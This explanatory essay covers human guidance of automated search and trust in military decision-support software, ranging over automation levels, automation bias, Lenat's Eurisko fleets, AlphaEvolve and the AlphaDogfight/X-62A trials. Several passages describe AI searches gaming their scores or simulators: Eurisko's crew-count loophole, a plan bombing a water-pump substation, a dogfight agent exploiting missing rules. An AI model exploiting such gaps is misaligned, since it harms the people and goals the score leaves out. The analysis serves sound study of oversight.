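# Human guidance of automated innovation and trust in machine recommendations in military settings

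## What it means to guide a machine's search and to trust its advice

In automated innovation, a machine produces new designs, plans or strategies by searching or learning, rather than carrying out a plan that somebody has already made. Armed forces are interested in it because much staff work involves choosing among more combinations than a staff can examine, such as which ships to buy on a fixed budget or which aircraft to send against which targets. Using software to make some of these choices raises the questions of how closely people should direct its search and how much weight a commander or operator should give its recommendations.

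The question of guidance arises when a designer gives a program the rules of a war game and a budget, and the program proposes a fleet, as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko did for a tournament in 1981. The designer has to decide how much to tell the program beforehand and whether to step in while it runs. The question of trust arises when software nominates someone as a possible target because data on their daily habits resembles data on people already under suspicion. An intelligence officer then has to decide whether to accept the nomination. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says that armed forces have reportedly already used software to produce such target lists.

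A fleet design can only do well or badly against the fleets it meets, but a target nomination contains a claim about the world, that this person is a fighter, which may be false. In practice, the question of how to guide a machine's search overlaps with the question of whether to trust its advice, because the commander receives a plan produced by a search as a recommendation.

### Where people can guide a search

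Human guidance is whatever people contribute to an automated search. "How much guidance?" is a hard question to answer as it stands, since people can contribute at several quite separate points:

1. Setting the goal. Somebody has to write down what counts as a good result. If the goal for the fleet is to win battles within the budget, and it leaves out the lives of the crews, the search will spend crews freely.
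2. Supplying knowledge. People can give the program past designs, rules of thumb and lists of things that never work, or they can give it the rules of the game and nothing else.
3. Correcting mid-way. Someone looks at half-finished results and throws out a family of designs that wins only through an error in the simulator.
4. Selecting results. The search turns up forty fleets and a person picks one.
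5. Approving use. Picking the best of forty is one decision and building it is another. The best of a bad lot can stay in the drawer.

People might give a program a goal and a set of rules, leave it to run unsupervised for a week, and then have a committee reject all but one of its designs. One observer could call this search unguided and another could say that people controlled it throughout, probably because they are considering different points in the process. It is more useful to ask at which points people should guide a search, and how firmly at each.

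Human guidance at one stage of a search only partly makes up for its absence at another. A committee can select only from the candidates the search has produced. If the goal was set as though crews were expendable, and every candidate fleet therefore fails to protect them, the committee cannot choose one that does, however carefully it selects.

Military concepts already divide the work along these lines. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) describes Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the US defence research agency DARPA in which software co-ordinates a scattered force of crewed and uncrewed units. The software uses its overview of the available forces to generate courses of action (the military term for candidate plans), and commanders choose among them. Mayer calls this a hybrid of human command and machine control. In terms of the list above, people mostly set the goal and make the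 selection, and the machine handles the steps in between.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, long before the present interest in AI, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and machines. At level one the computer offers no help. At level two it lists the alternatives, at level three it narrows them to a few, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level seven upward it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. At level ten it acts without any reference to the person.

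The scale is mostly about choosing and acting. It has little to offer on a system that collects and sorts information and then leaves the choice to someone else, and a great deal of military software does just that. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each of the four to its own degree. For a strike on a missile launcher, the two ends of each range might look like this:

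| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An analyst points a camera and watches the feed | Software steers the sensors and merges their data |
| Analysing it | The analyst compares images by eye | Software marks an object as a probable launcher |
| Choosing | An officer draws up the target list | Software ranks the targets and proposes a weapon for each |
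| Acting | A crew enters the coordinates and fires | Software fires |

A system is then described by four settings, one for each function, instead of a single number. The fleet-design program is set high on choosing and at zero on acting, since it builds no ships. The software behind the intelligence officer's screen may be set high on the first three functions and at zero on the last.

In this scheme, the familiar loop terms all describe human control over the step from choosing to acting. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither. These roles correspond roughly to level five, level six and the top of the old scale. Mayer cites a 2015 paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz that treats the loop as only one of three dimensions of autonomy, along with the complexity of the machine and the type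 of function it performs.

Switching modes on the US Patriot air-defence system changes who engages a target. In manual mode, Blanchard and Bruun explain, the operator engages the selected target. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it without the operator, who moves from being in the loop to being on the loop at best. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that how a system is classified can depend more on its configuration, rules of engagement and chain of command than on anything intrinsic to it.

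"A person is in the loop" therefore describes only one of the four functions. An officer who must approve every strike may be reviewing a list of objects that software identified and ranked, using data that software also gathered. The approval is still a human decision, but it relies on machine work at every earlier step, and its value as a check depends on what the officer can find out about that work.

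### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still cite for its definitions, treats trust as an attitude. A person trusts an agent, human or machine, to the extent that they expect it to help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

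Trust influences how much people rely on a machine, but circumstances often do too. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also matter. An officer with grave doubts about a target list may still follow it because there is nothing else to go on before the deadline. Nobody can therefore safely infer how much people trust a machine from how much they rely on it, or the reverse.

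Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. In *Trusted Partners*, a paper on military teams of people and machines, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) list questionnaires, physiological signals such as brain activity, and observation of whether people take a system's advice as ways researchers measure trust. In Lee and See's terms, the last of these measures reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, also insist on the distinction, and ask researchers to check whether people's reliance keeps pace with changes in a system's performance.

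The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a rival definition in 1995, in which trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. This makes trust an intention rather than an attitude. The two definitions are compatible if the attitude comes first and the willingness results from weighing how much a person trusts the machine against how much they think they could lose. An officer might then be willing to let a piece of software schedule trucks but not nominate people, even though their opinion of the software is the same in both cases.

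Some writers object to using the word "trust" for machines, because trust between people presupposes goodwill and the possibility of betrayal, and a targeting program has no motives. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) set out this objection but keep the word, using it to mean positive expectations about how a system will perform, with no assumption about its motives. This seems reasonable, but they add that trust in a system usually includes trust in its suppliers, who do have motives.

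Safety depends on whether trust is deserved. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is at the task and in the conditions at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's capability, which leads to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it, which leads to disuse. They add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a sensor's accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 60 per cent in fog and the operator's confidence falls only from 90 to 85, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts of a system, so that an operator can trust the tracking of a vehicle but doubt the estimate of how many civilians are near it, even though both appear on the same display.

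Trust needs to be specific in war because one system may produce outputs of very unequal quality, and a single level of trust would be too high for some or too low for others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished in 2025 between predictions that rest on physical laws and predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Software that computes where a missile will land may deserve great trust in that calculation but very little when it forecasts what the enemy commander will do next.

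### Advice right or wrong, followed or rejected

Each time a machine gives advice, the advice is right or wrong and the person follows or rejects it. That makes four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Sound reliance | Disuse; as a pattern, algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Sound rejection |

Automation bias is following wrong machine advice, or missing something because the machine gave no alert. The second case fits the table if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is there. Some definitions are broader. The one that Blanchard and Bruun quote covers any tendency to place more confidence in a system's outputs than in one's own critical thinking, which would include cases where the system is right.

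Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that is right, or that is more reliable than the alternative. The definition includes reliability because one mistaken decision to overrule a system is little evidence of aversion. An officer shows aversion by regularly preferring a worse source of advice because the better one is a machine.

The person deciding can accept or reject a system's nomination but cannot see whether it is right. Suppose that a system is right in 90 nominations out of 100, and that an officer who has been told to be more sceptical rejects 20 of the 100 without being able to tell good from bad. On average, 18 of those 20 would be right and 2 would be wrong, so the officer would reject right and wrong nominations at the same rate. By this count, a human check improves matters only if it picks out wrong nominations more often than chance would.

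Counting errors equally treats them as equally harmful, which they may not be. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *W* the harm from following wrong advice and *R* the harm from rejecting right advice. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W* from following the advice and *pR* from rejecting it, so following is better only when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *R*). If killing a civilian by mistake is nine times as bad as letting a real target go, an officer should follow only advice that is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. An officer who rejects a target nomination that they think is 80 per cent likely to be right may therefore have perfectly calibrated trust and no aversion to algorithms. There are no agreed figures for *W* and *R* in war, and many people would object to assigning them, but even without exact figures, the same level of trust can justify following advice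 in one task and rejecting it in another.

### What a military decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an assessment or a recommendation, which that person may accept or reject. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of such software: describing, by filtering reports and flagging the relevant ones; predicting, for instance where enemy troops will move; and recommending, by nominating targets or presenting a course of action as the best available. A given system may do only one of these. Older systems followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, but the current debate concerns systems that use machine learning, including large language models, to combine many sources of data.

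On paper, an autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support system. Sari (2026) quotes the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If such a weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

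Most of the software's work comes before anyone fires. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an analysis from the International Committee of the Red Cross, locates its current use upstream of the use of force, in planning and targeting, and also in judging the effects of attacks. Blanchard and Bruun condense several armed forces' doctrines into a cycle of four phases, which in practice overlap and loop back:

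- Commanders set the overall goals. Direct support from AI at this phase is, in Blanchard and Bruun's judgement, still more an aspiration than a fact.
- Staffs identify targets, put them in order and match each to a means of attack. Here software nominates and ranks targets, and some developers offer chatbots that help to choose a munition.
- Forces carry out the mission. Software helps to track the target and shows which weapons are available. An autonomous weapon operates in this phase only.
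- Analysts assess the result, and software can help to estimate the damage.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), another CSET paper, describes the 72-hour cycle by which US forces plan a day's air sorties. Staffs develop and rank targets between 60 and 36 hours before the day begins, match weapons and aircraft to them between 48 and 18 hours before, and write the formal orders in the six hours after that. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not think software can replace the crews' judgement about which weapons a mission needs, though it can gather the facts about what is available. They think it is well suited to allocating aircraft across all the missions, which they compare to the way delivery companies route parcels. Allocating aircraft this way is an automated search, and the commander would receive its result as a recommended plan.

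Their definition of an AI-enabled decision-support system covers more than advice. Such a system takes in many kinds of data, generates information for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, shares its picture with others, connects directly to existing military systems, and automates some of the steps that carry out a decision. Once a person approves a target, for example, the US military's Maven Smart System sends the target data and fire orders to the artillery. Software of this kind therefore analyzes data before the person's approval and helps carry out the decision afterward.

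## The case for letting the machine search freely

One view is that people should set the goal and test the results, but not intervene in the search itself. The reasoning is that experts such as ship designers recognise a good design largely by its likeness to good designs they have seen before. This filters out nonsense efficiently, but it also filters out good designs that look like nonsense, and nobody notices the loss because those designs are never tested. A program that tries every candidate in simulation can select designs by how often they win, however bad they look.

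The argument for letting the machine search freely requires only that some good designs lie where experts do not look, and that trials are easy enough to run to make searching there worthwhile. The machine need not be cleverer than the expert. The argument is strongest against letting experts correct the search partway through. An unusual family of designs may need many rounds of improvement before it outperforms a familiar one, so an expert who prunes unfinished results will tend to discard it before it has caught up.

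The usual example is Lenat's Eurisko, a program whose fleets won a war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that experienced players jeered at both fleets. He thought most human designers were carrying over rules that hold in real life, whereas a program without common sense could explore the rulebook with "few preconceptions about what an optimal design might be".

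### The game and the program

The tournament used Trillion Credit Squadron, a competition based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each entrant had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of ships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about costs and constraints. Armour protected a ship but made it less agile, a stronger engine needed more fuel, and the fleet had to include ships that could refuel the others. Battle tactics were mostly trivial, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

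Lenat estimated that each ship had about 50 parameters, with roughly ten possible values for each. That gives about 10^50 designs for a single ship, and a fleet could hold up to 100 different designs, so no computer could try them all. The game's publishers had used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under a budget, and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Most entrants arrived at something similar, as did Lenat, who started Eurisko with a fleet of 20 large ships.

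He also typed in 146 concepts by hand, among them armour, agility, missile and fleet battle. Each concept was a record with labelled slots. One slot in the energy gun's record pointed to a separate record of the gun's chances of hitting, and another, called Worth, held a value from 0 to 1,000. The gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 after many simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to it.

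A stock of heuristics, or rules of thumb, changed the designs. Many were extremely general. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes one that applies to anything that takes two inputs of the same kind, and recommends trying the same thing in both places. In arithmetic, it turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. In the fleet game, where a carrier normally brings fighters to the battle, it suggested a fighter that carries itself. The game's rules happened to make this very effective, since the fighter could drop the extra equipment on arrival.

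Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same kind of record as its other concepts, so one heuristic could operate on another. In an example Lenat gives, a heuristic labelled H12 had succeeded many times, and the program applied another heuristic, which was to generalise anything with such a record. It copied H12 and changed AND to OR in the copy's list of conditions. The copy's conditions were met far more often, but it was useful no more often, so the program deleted it. The program then wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and tracked how well each did.

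For the fleets, the program repeated a cycle:

1. It altered an existing fleet, for example by changing the number of ships or their weapons, and discarded any result that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It listed the differences between winner and loser, and framed several design rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner.
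4. It checked those rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.
5. It used the surviving rules to steer the next round of alterations.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The program then kept all the rules involved at a lower worth and tried a very different fleet. Lenat left it running overnight on one or more Xerox computers, and by August 1982 it had used 1,300 hours of machine time. The first winning fleet came after some 10,000 battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account based partly on an interview with Lenat.

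### The two winning fleets

The early alterations were random, but patterns soon appeared. Fleets did better with more and smaller ships, and armour was worth more than agility. Eurisko also produced a general rule that the right choice in this game was nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. The 1981 fleet had 96 of a possible 100 ships, and most had an agility of 2, just above the minimum.

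A hobbyist's reconstruction in *Note to Self* (2025) lists the fleet ship by ship. Seventy-five of the 96 were identical armoured missile ships of 11,100 tons, built into hollowed-out asteroids because asteroids were cheap. The rest were specialists, the oddest of which were small, unarmed and so agile that no normal weapon could hit them. Lenat traces these to an accident in one simulation, where the only survivor of a beaten fleet was a lifeboat that the winners failed to hit round after round. The program made such a ship a standard part of its fleets. It then found a slow, unarmoured ship with one enormous, easily aimed gun that could destroy an enemy's lifeboat, but no opponent had brought one.

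In a typical battle, 20 large ships faced Eurisko's 96. After the first exchange of fire, the opponent had 15 ships and Eurisko had 81. After the second the numbers were 11 and 70, and after the fourth they were 1 and 46. One opponent calculated the likely result and resigned without firing. The finalist had a heavily armoured fleet much like Eurisko's, but no way to counter its agile ships. He surrendered after Lenat pointed out that if Eurisko's side began to lose, Lenat could leave one agile ship in front, withdraw the rest of the fleet for repairs and restart the battle as often as he liked.

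The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs during battle among other things, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so before the event. He said the program would have needed longer than that to settle on a design in the first year. But many of its general heuristics still applied, including the one about near-extremes, and it produced a very fast fleet with no armour, almost the reverse of the first. This fleet also won. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he did not enter.

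### How free the search was

Eurisko is a strange example of free search, because Lenat reviewed what the program had produced after every 12 hours or so of machine time. By his own account in *EURISKO*, he removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and the program with 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone.

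According to Lenat, the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the rest, and sometimes caught faulty rules that the program would have taken a very long time to correct. If this is right, much of his 60 per cent of the credit was for saving time, and a faster computer might not have needed that help. A defender of free search can fairly say that Lenat removed rules because they were wrong and kept the ugly ship designs.

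The self-carrying fighter makes this defence harder, because the defence assumes that human taste discards good ideas because they look odd. Lenat writes that Eurisko came across the idea more or less by accident and undervalued it. He believed that heuristics it acquired later would have rated the idea highly, but at the time a person seems to have recognised the value of the bizarre design when the program did not.

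It is also hard to know what the 60/40 figure measures. Lenat does not report running the fleet search without the morning cull, or continuing to cull while the program made only random changes. Either test would have helped to separate his contribution from the program's. The closest comparison in *EURISKO* comes from a different task, a simulation of evolving animals, which made almost no progress when mutations were random and rapid progress when heuristics guided them. Lenat gives no figures for that comparison. The split is therefore his impression of his own work, and a commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online discussion of the case, suspected that even 40 per cent overstated the program's share, because Lenat was trying to promote the program.

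For a long time outsiders could do little to settle the matter, because Lenat never released the source code. The closest independent test came from Kenneth Haase at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who calls Eurisko "controversial" in *Discovery Systems* (1986) and describes his own reimplementation, Cyrano. He had read the published reports, talked with Lenat and spent some hours using the original. His prototype copied most of Eurisko's control structure and way of representing concepts, and it reproduced about half the reported performance of AM, Lenat's earlier program for discovering mathematics. This is decent evidence that programs of this kind can find things, but it doesn't tell us about the fleets, since Haase did not attempt the Traveller task.

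Both men's accounts of AM also show that a person who chooses the language of a search guides it a great deal, even if they never intervene again. AM found concepts such as prime numbers by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lenat came to think that this had worked largely because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that a small change to a short definition often gave another meaningful definition. When he tried the same approach on heuristics, which were then long blocks of code, the results were nearly always useless. He made progress only after years of redesigning the language he wrote them in. Haase adds that the system must keep its new concepts in a form that it can go on working with, or it will run out of useful discoveries. AM did run out, and by Johnson's account the share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per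 cent to under 10 per cent.

A proper test of Eurisko may now be possible. In 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer found the code in a public archive of old Stanford files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes the find and reports that another user has since run Eurisko almost unchanged. The archive includes files related to Traveller, and according to a forum post, *eurisko lives*, the people restoring the program promised to release that material later. Somebody could then use those files to run the fleet search both with and without a person weeding the results.

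### Whether the game was easy to exploit

The opening post of *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* raises the sharpest doubt about Eurisko's victory, which is that Trillion Credit Squadron may be vulnerable to anyone who simulates it enough times. If so, the victory reveals more about the game than about Eurisko, and an ordinary genetic algorithm, which mutates designs and keeps the winners, should find similar fleets without heuristics that rewrite heuristics. The post proposed trying this, but nobody in the discussion had done so.

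There are good reasons for the suspicion. Lenat puts most tournament battles at two to four hours, so a person fighting 10,000 of them by hand, eight hours a day, would need about ten years. One commenter suggests that entrants may also have approached the game as role-players who wanted a proper-looking navy, while Lenat wanted to win. And a fleet similar to Eurisko's, though less extreme, took second place. If the runner-up designed it without a computer, then at least one person was willing to take an ugly design seriously.

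The victory may also have been smaller than Lenat's description suggests. The 1981 event was a six-round knockout, so Eurisko beat at most six opponents, most of whom probably had fleets much like each other's. Lenat described it as a national tournament that made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. *Note to Self*, written by a hobbyist, is a weak source but a careful one. It reports three such competitions in 1981, each with its own winner, and no play-off between them.

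Two facts support the opposite view. The publishers had also used a computer, but their model led them to the 20 big ships, probably because a linear model leaves out the thresholds and interactions that made the odd fleets so strong. The result therefore depended on what the computer did, not just on using one. The 1982 win is better evidence, because the rules had changed and the time was short. It suggests that the program had learned something about the game in general, although Lenat had also had a year to learn about it.

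On balance, Eurisko is evidence that experts can overlook winning designs and that cheap simulation can find them. It is much weaker evidence that people should stay out of the search.

### Later searches with less help

The board game Go provides a cleaner comparison between free search and learning from human experts, of a kind that is missing for Eurisko. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, trained a program called AlphaGo Zero only on games against itself, starting from random moves. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design on the games of human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The rules of Go provided a check on the search because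 they settle who has won each game.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is closer to Eurisko. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results. Language models then propose changes to the code, and the system keeps the versions that score well. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method they knew of for that case, which dated from 1969. Anyone can check this by multiplying out the algebra. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. It also produced a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers. The engineers tested the rule in a simulator built on past workloads and then in live use, where measurements confirmed that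 it recovered on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. The check works even if no referee can follow the argument, though somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematicians think it means. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported that month. The manuscripts are weaker evidence about guidance than the other two cases, since a finished proof looks the same however much help the model had. They do show why mathematics suits a free search so well, because it hardly matters where an idea came from once a program has checked the proof.

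### Why free search needs a cheap and faithful test

All these searches could test candidates with little effort, and the tests measured what people wanted to know. Lenat recognized the need for this early, and one of his conditions for automated discovery is that the program must be able to carry out experiments or simulate them. A program that proposed experiments in molecular genetics would have to wait each time for somebody to do the laboratory work.

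The length of each trial matters because good designs are rare in a wide search. In another of Eurisko's tasks, designing microchip components, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. A computer can simulate 500 candidates in a few days. If each trial were a week-long naval exercise, 500 trials would take almost ten years. Lenat thought the task would have been out of reach at the time if the rate had been one in a billion, and that nobody would need the program if it were one in five.

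The test also has to be more accurate when good candidates are rare, so people who stop using expert taste as a filter need a much better test to replace it. If a share *f* of candidates is good, and the test passes every good candidate and a share *e* of the bad ones, then the share of passed candidates that are good is *f*/(*f* + (1 − *f*)*e*). Suppose the test wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad designs. If an expert has already narrowed the field until one design in five is good, about 96 per cent of those that pass will be good. If a free search draws on a field where one in 500 is good, the figure falls to about 17 per cent, so five out of six apparent successes are false. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent raises it only to about two-thirds.

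Whether a test is faithful depends on what it is meant to test. Eurisko's simulator used the same rulebook as the tournament, so it was a nearly perfect test of what would win there, though close to worthless as a test of warships. Under the rules, for example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that the program had mostly found such loopholes and that little of what it found would apply to real naval design. But he aimed to win the tournament, and loopholes served that aim as well as insights would have.

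More searching does not overcome this limit. Lenat points out that a program experimenting in a simulator of Newtonian physics may rediscover Newton's laws in some form but will never arrive at relativity, because the simulator contains no relativistic effects. A simulator of war likewise contains only what its builders put there, including their guesses about what the enemy will do. A free search will exploit any wrong guess, which is one of the main reasons for wanting people to direct it throughout.

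Some military problems have a good test. Engineers can measure a new antenna in a test chamber, however odd it looks. If software proposes an unfamiliar way to assign aircraft to the next day's missions, a staff can check by arithmetic that each aircraft has enough range, fuel and time. The staff has no comparable way to check a plan that depends on an enemy commander losing his nerve, and if such a plan looks wrong to an experienced officer, it may simply be wrong.

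## The case for human direction throughout the search

A search optimizes for its written goal, and in war that goal leaves out much of what people care about. A staff can easily score a plan by how many enemy vehicles it destroys. It is much harder to score whether the harm to civilians would be lawful, whether a strike near a border would bring in a neighbouring state, or how long an ally will keep lending its airfields. Planners tend to omit these factors because they are hard to quantify, so the search doesn't account for them when it scores plans. On this view, people have to correct the search while it runs as well as judge its results.

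In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) applied this argument to nuclear war. He thought armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. Wiener warned that if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, a machine might sacrifice national survival to win "a nominal victory on points".

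Wiener also explained why it may be too late to intervene if people wait to judge the result. A learning machine works faster than people do, and its designers do not follow its steps. An off switch is of little use if they don't know where the search is heading, because they may not know that they should stop it. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about his body's position.

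None of this depends on the machine being defective. A good search finds the gaps in a goal sooner than a poor one does.

### How a search exploits its goal

The trouble usually develops in this order:

1. People write a score that stands in for what they want. On ordinary plans the score works well enough, because the officers who draw up ordinary plans already avoid the things it leaves out.
2. The search tries plans that no officer would draw up, and keeps the ones that score higher.
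3. Some of these score higher because they are better, and others because they use up something that the score does not count.
4. Real improvements get harder to find, while the uncounted things stay free. The leading plans rely on them more and more.

In this invented example, a military staff wants to delay an enemy supply train. It asks software for the plan with the highest score, counting one point for each hour of delay and subtracting two for each aircraft sortie. Nobody mentions the local water supply. The table's fifth column shows how many points the staff would have subtracted for harm to the water supply if someone had asked.

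| Plan | Hours of delay | Sorties | Score | Cost left out | Score with that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater the track | 20 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Drop the rail bridge | 48 | 10 | 28 | 6 | 22 |
| Bomb the substation that powers the signals | 44 | 2 | 40 | 100 | −60 |

The bridge also carries the road to a clinic, and the substation powers the pumps that bring water to a town of 60,000 people. The substation plan ranks first by 12 points only because the score omits the pumps, and it ranks last by 72 points when they are included.

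An officer who reads the finished plan sees that it takes two sorties against a substation and causes 44 hours of delay. She can reject it if she happens to ask about the pumps, but by then the software may have spent all night planning attacks on power supplies, and the next nine plans on the list may target substations too. If someone checks the search after the first hour and asks what else the power runs, the staff can include the loss of the pumps in the score and use the rest of the night to search for better ways to destroy a bridge.

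Directing a search is partly a way of finding out what the goal is, because people often notice that they care about something only when they see a plan that would destroy it. A defender of free search could say that the staff should have written a better score, one that included the water from the start. They should have, but the list of things that might belong in a score has no end. Lenat's fleet program, for example, came up with a ship that sank itself once damaged so as not to slow the others, and it is hard to imagine anyone thinking to forbid that in advance.

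### Why a winner in simulation can fail outside it

A search can also go wrong when the score is complete, because the simulator that works out the score is inaccurate:

1. The builders fit the simulator to data from familiar situations. It is fairly accurate there and more of a guess everywhere else.
2. The search tries designs of every kind, including many for which the simulator is guessing.
3. Some guesses are too harsh and others too generous. The search drops the designs that got harsh guesses and keeps the ones that got generous guesses.
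4. The winner owes part of its result to the simulator's mistakes, and it loses that part in the field.

Random errors are enough to cause this. Suppose all the designs are equally good, and the simulator's score for each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 designs will appear about 8 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 will appear about 16 points better, even though it is no better than the other designs.

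The remedy is to test half-finished designs outside the simulator, see what goes wrong, and change the simulator or the limits before the search continues. People have to choose those tests and decide what to change. American work on machine-learned air combat has gone through this process, some of it in public.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The best agents had learned by trial and error, with a reward for doing well, a method called reinforcement learning. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot and beat him 5–0. DeMay, White and colleagues, who helped to run the event at Johns Hopkins University, concede in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that the top agents had "some unrealistic characteristics,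 such as perfect state information".

According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, the agent always had exact data on both aircraft. The gun was modelled as a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long that did damage whenever the target was inside it, so the agent did not have to learn when to fire. In training, real pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots from nearly head-on. The simulation left out both rules, and both aircraft routinely broke them. One simplification favoured the human, who sat in a chair and felt none of the forces of a hard turn.

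Heron's agent won by turning hard towards its opponent and shooting from ahead, a tactic that exploited the simulation's exact data and missing rules. "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," said Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, according to Fortune (2020).

Heron had also corrected its agent. Aviation Week reports that in earlier trials Heron's agents descended to the minimum permitted altitude in almost half of all defensive situations, and that the developers concentrated on eliminating this before the final. In the fifth fight, Banger took the combat down to that altitude, hoping to exploit the old weakness, but the tactic failed. A developer who had looked only at wins and losses might have missed the problem until a pilot exploited it.

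The next stage used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. After the first flights in December 2022, DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentioned "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but did not specify them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* later reported one. In it, DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, says that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added such rules before the live dogfights. In 2020, however, the same magazine had reported that Heron's agent kept within the F-16's limits. Both statements could be true if they refer to different simulations, or if the earlier simulation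 modelled the aircraft's flight but not the strain on its frame.

In 2023 a machine-learning agent flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, though many of those changes were probably ordinary engineering. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but never had to during the dogfights. Engineers could also load a revised agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off.

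Hefron would not say who won, because the results are classified, and he told Breaking Defense (2024) that the question misses much of what the flights tested. But the answer would help here, because the public record shows that agents under close human direction flew safely, but not how much of their advantage in simulation they kept under the new limits.

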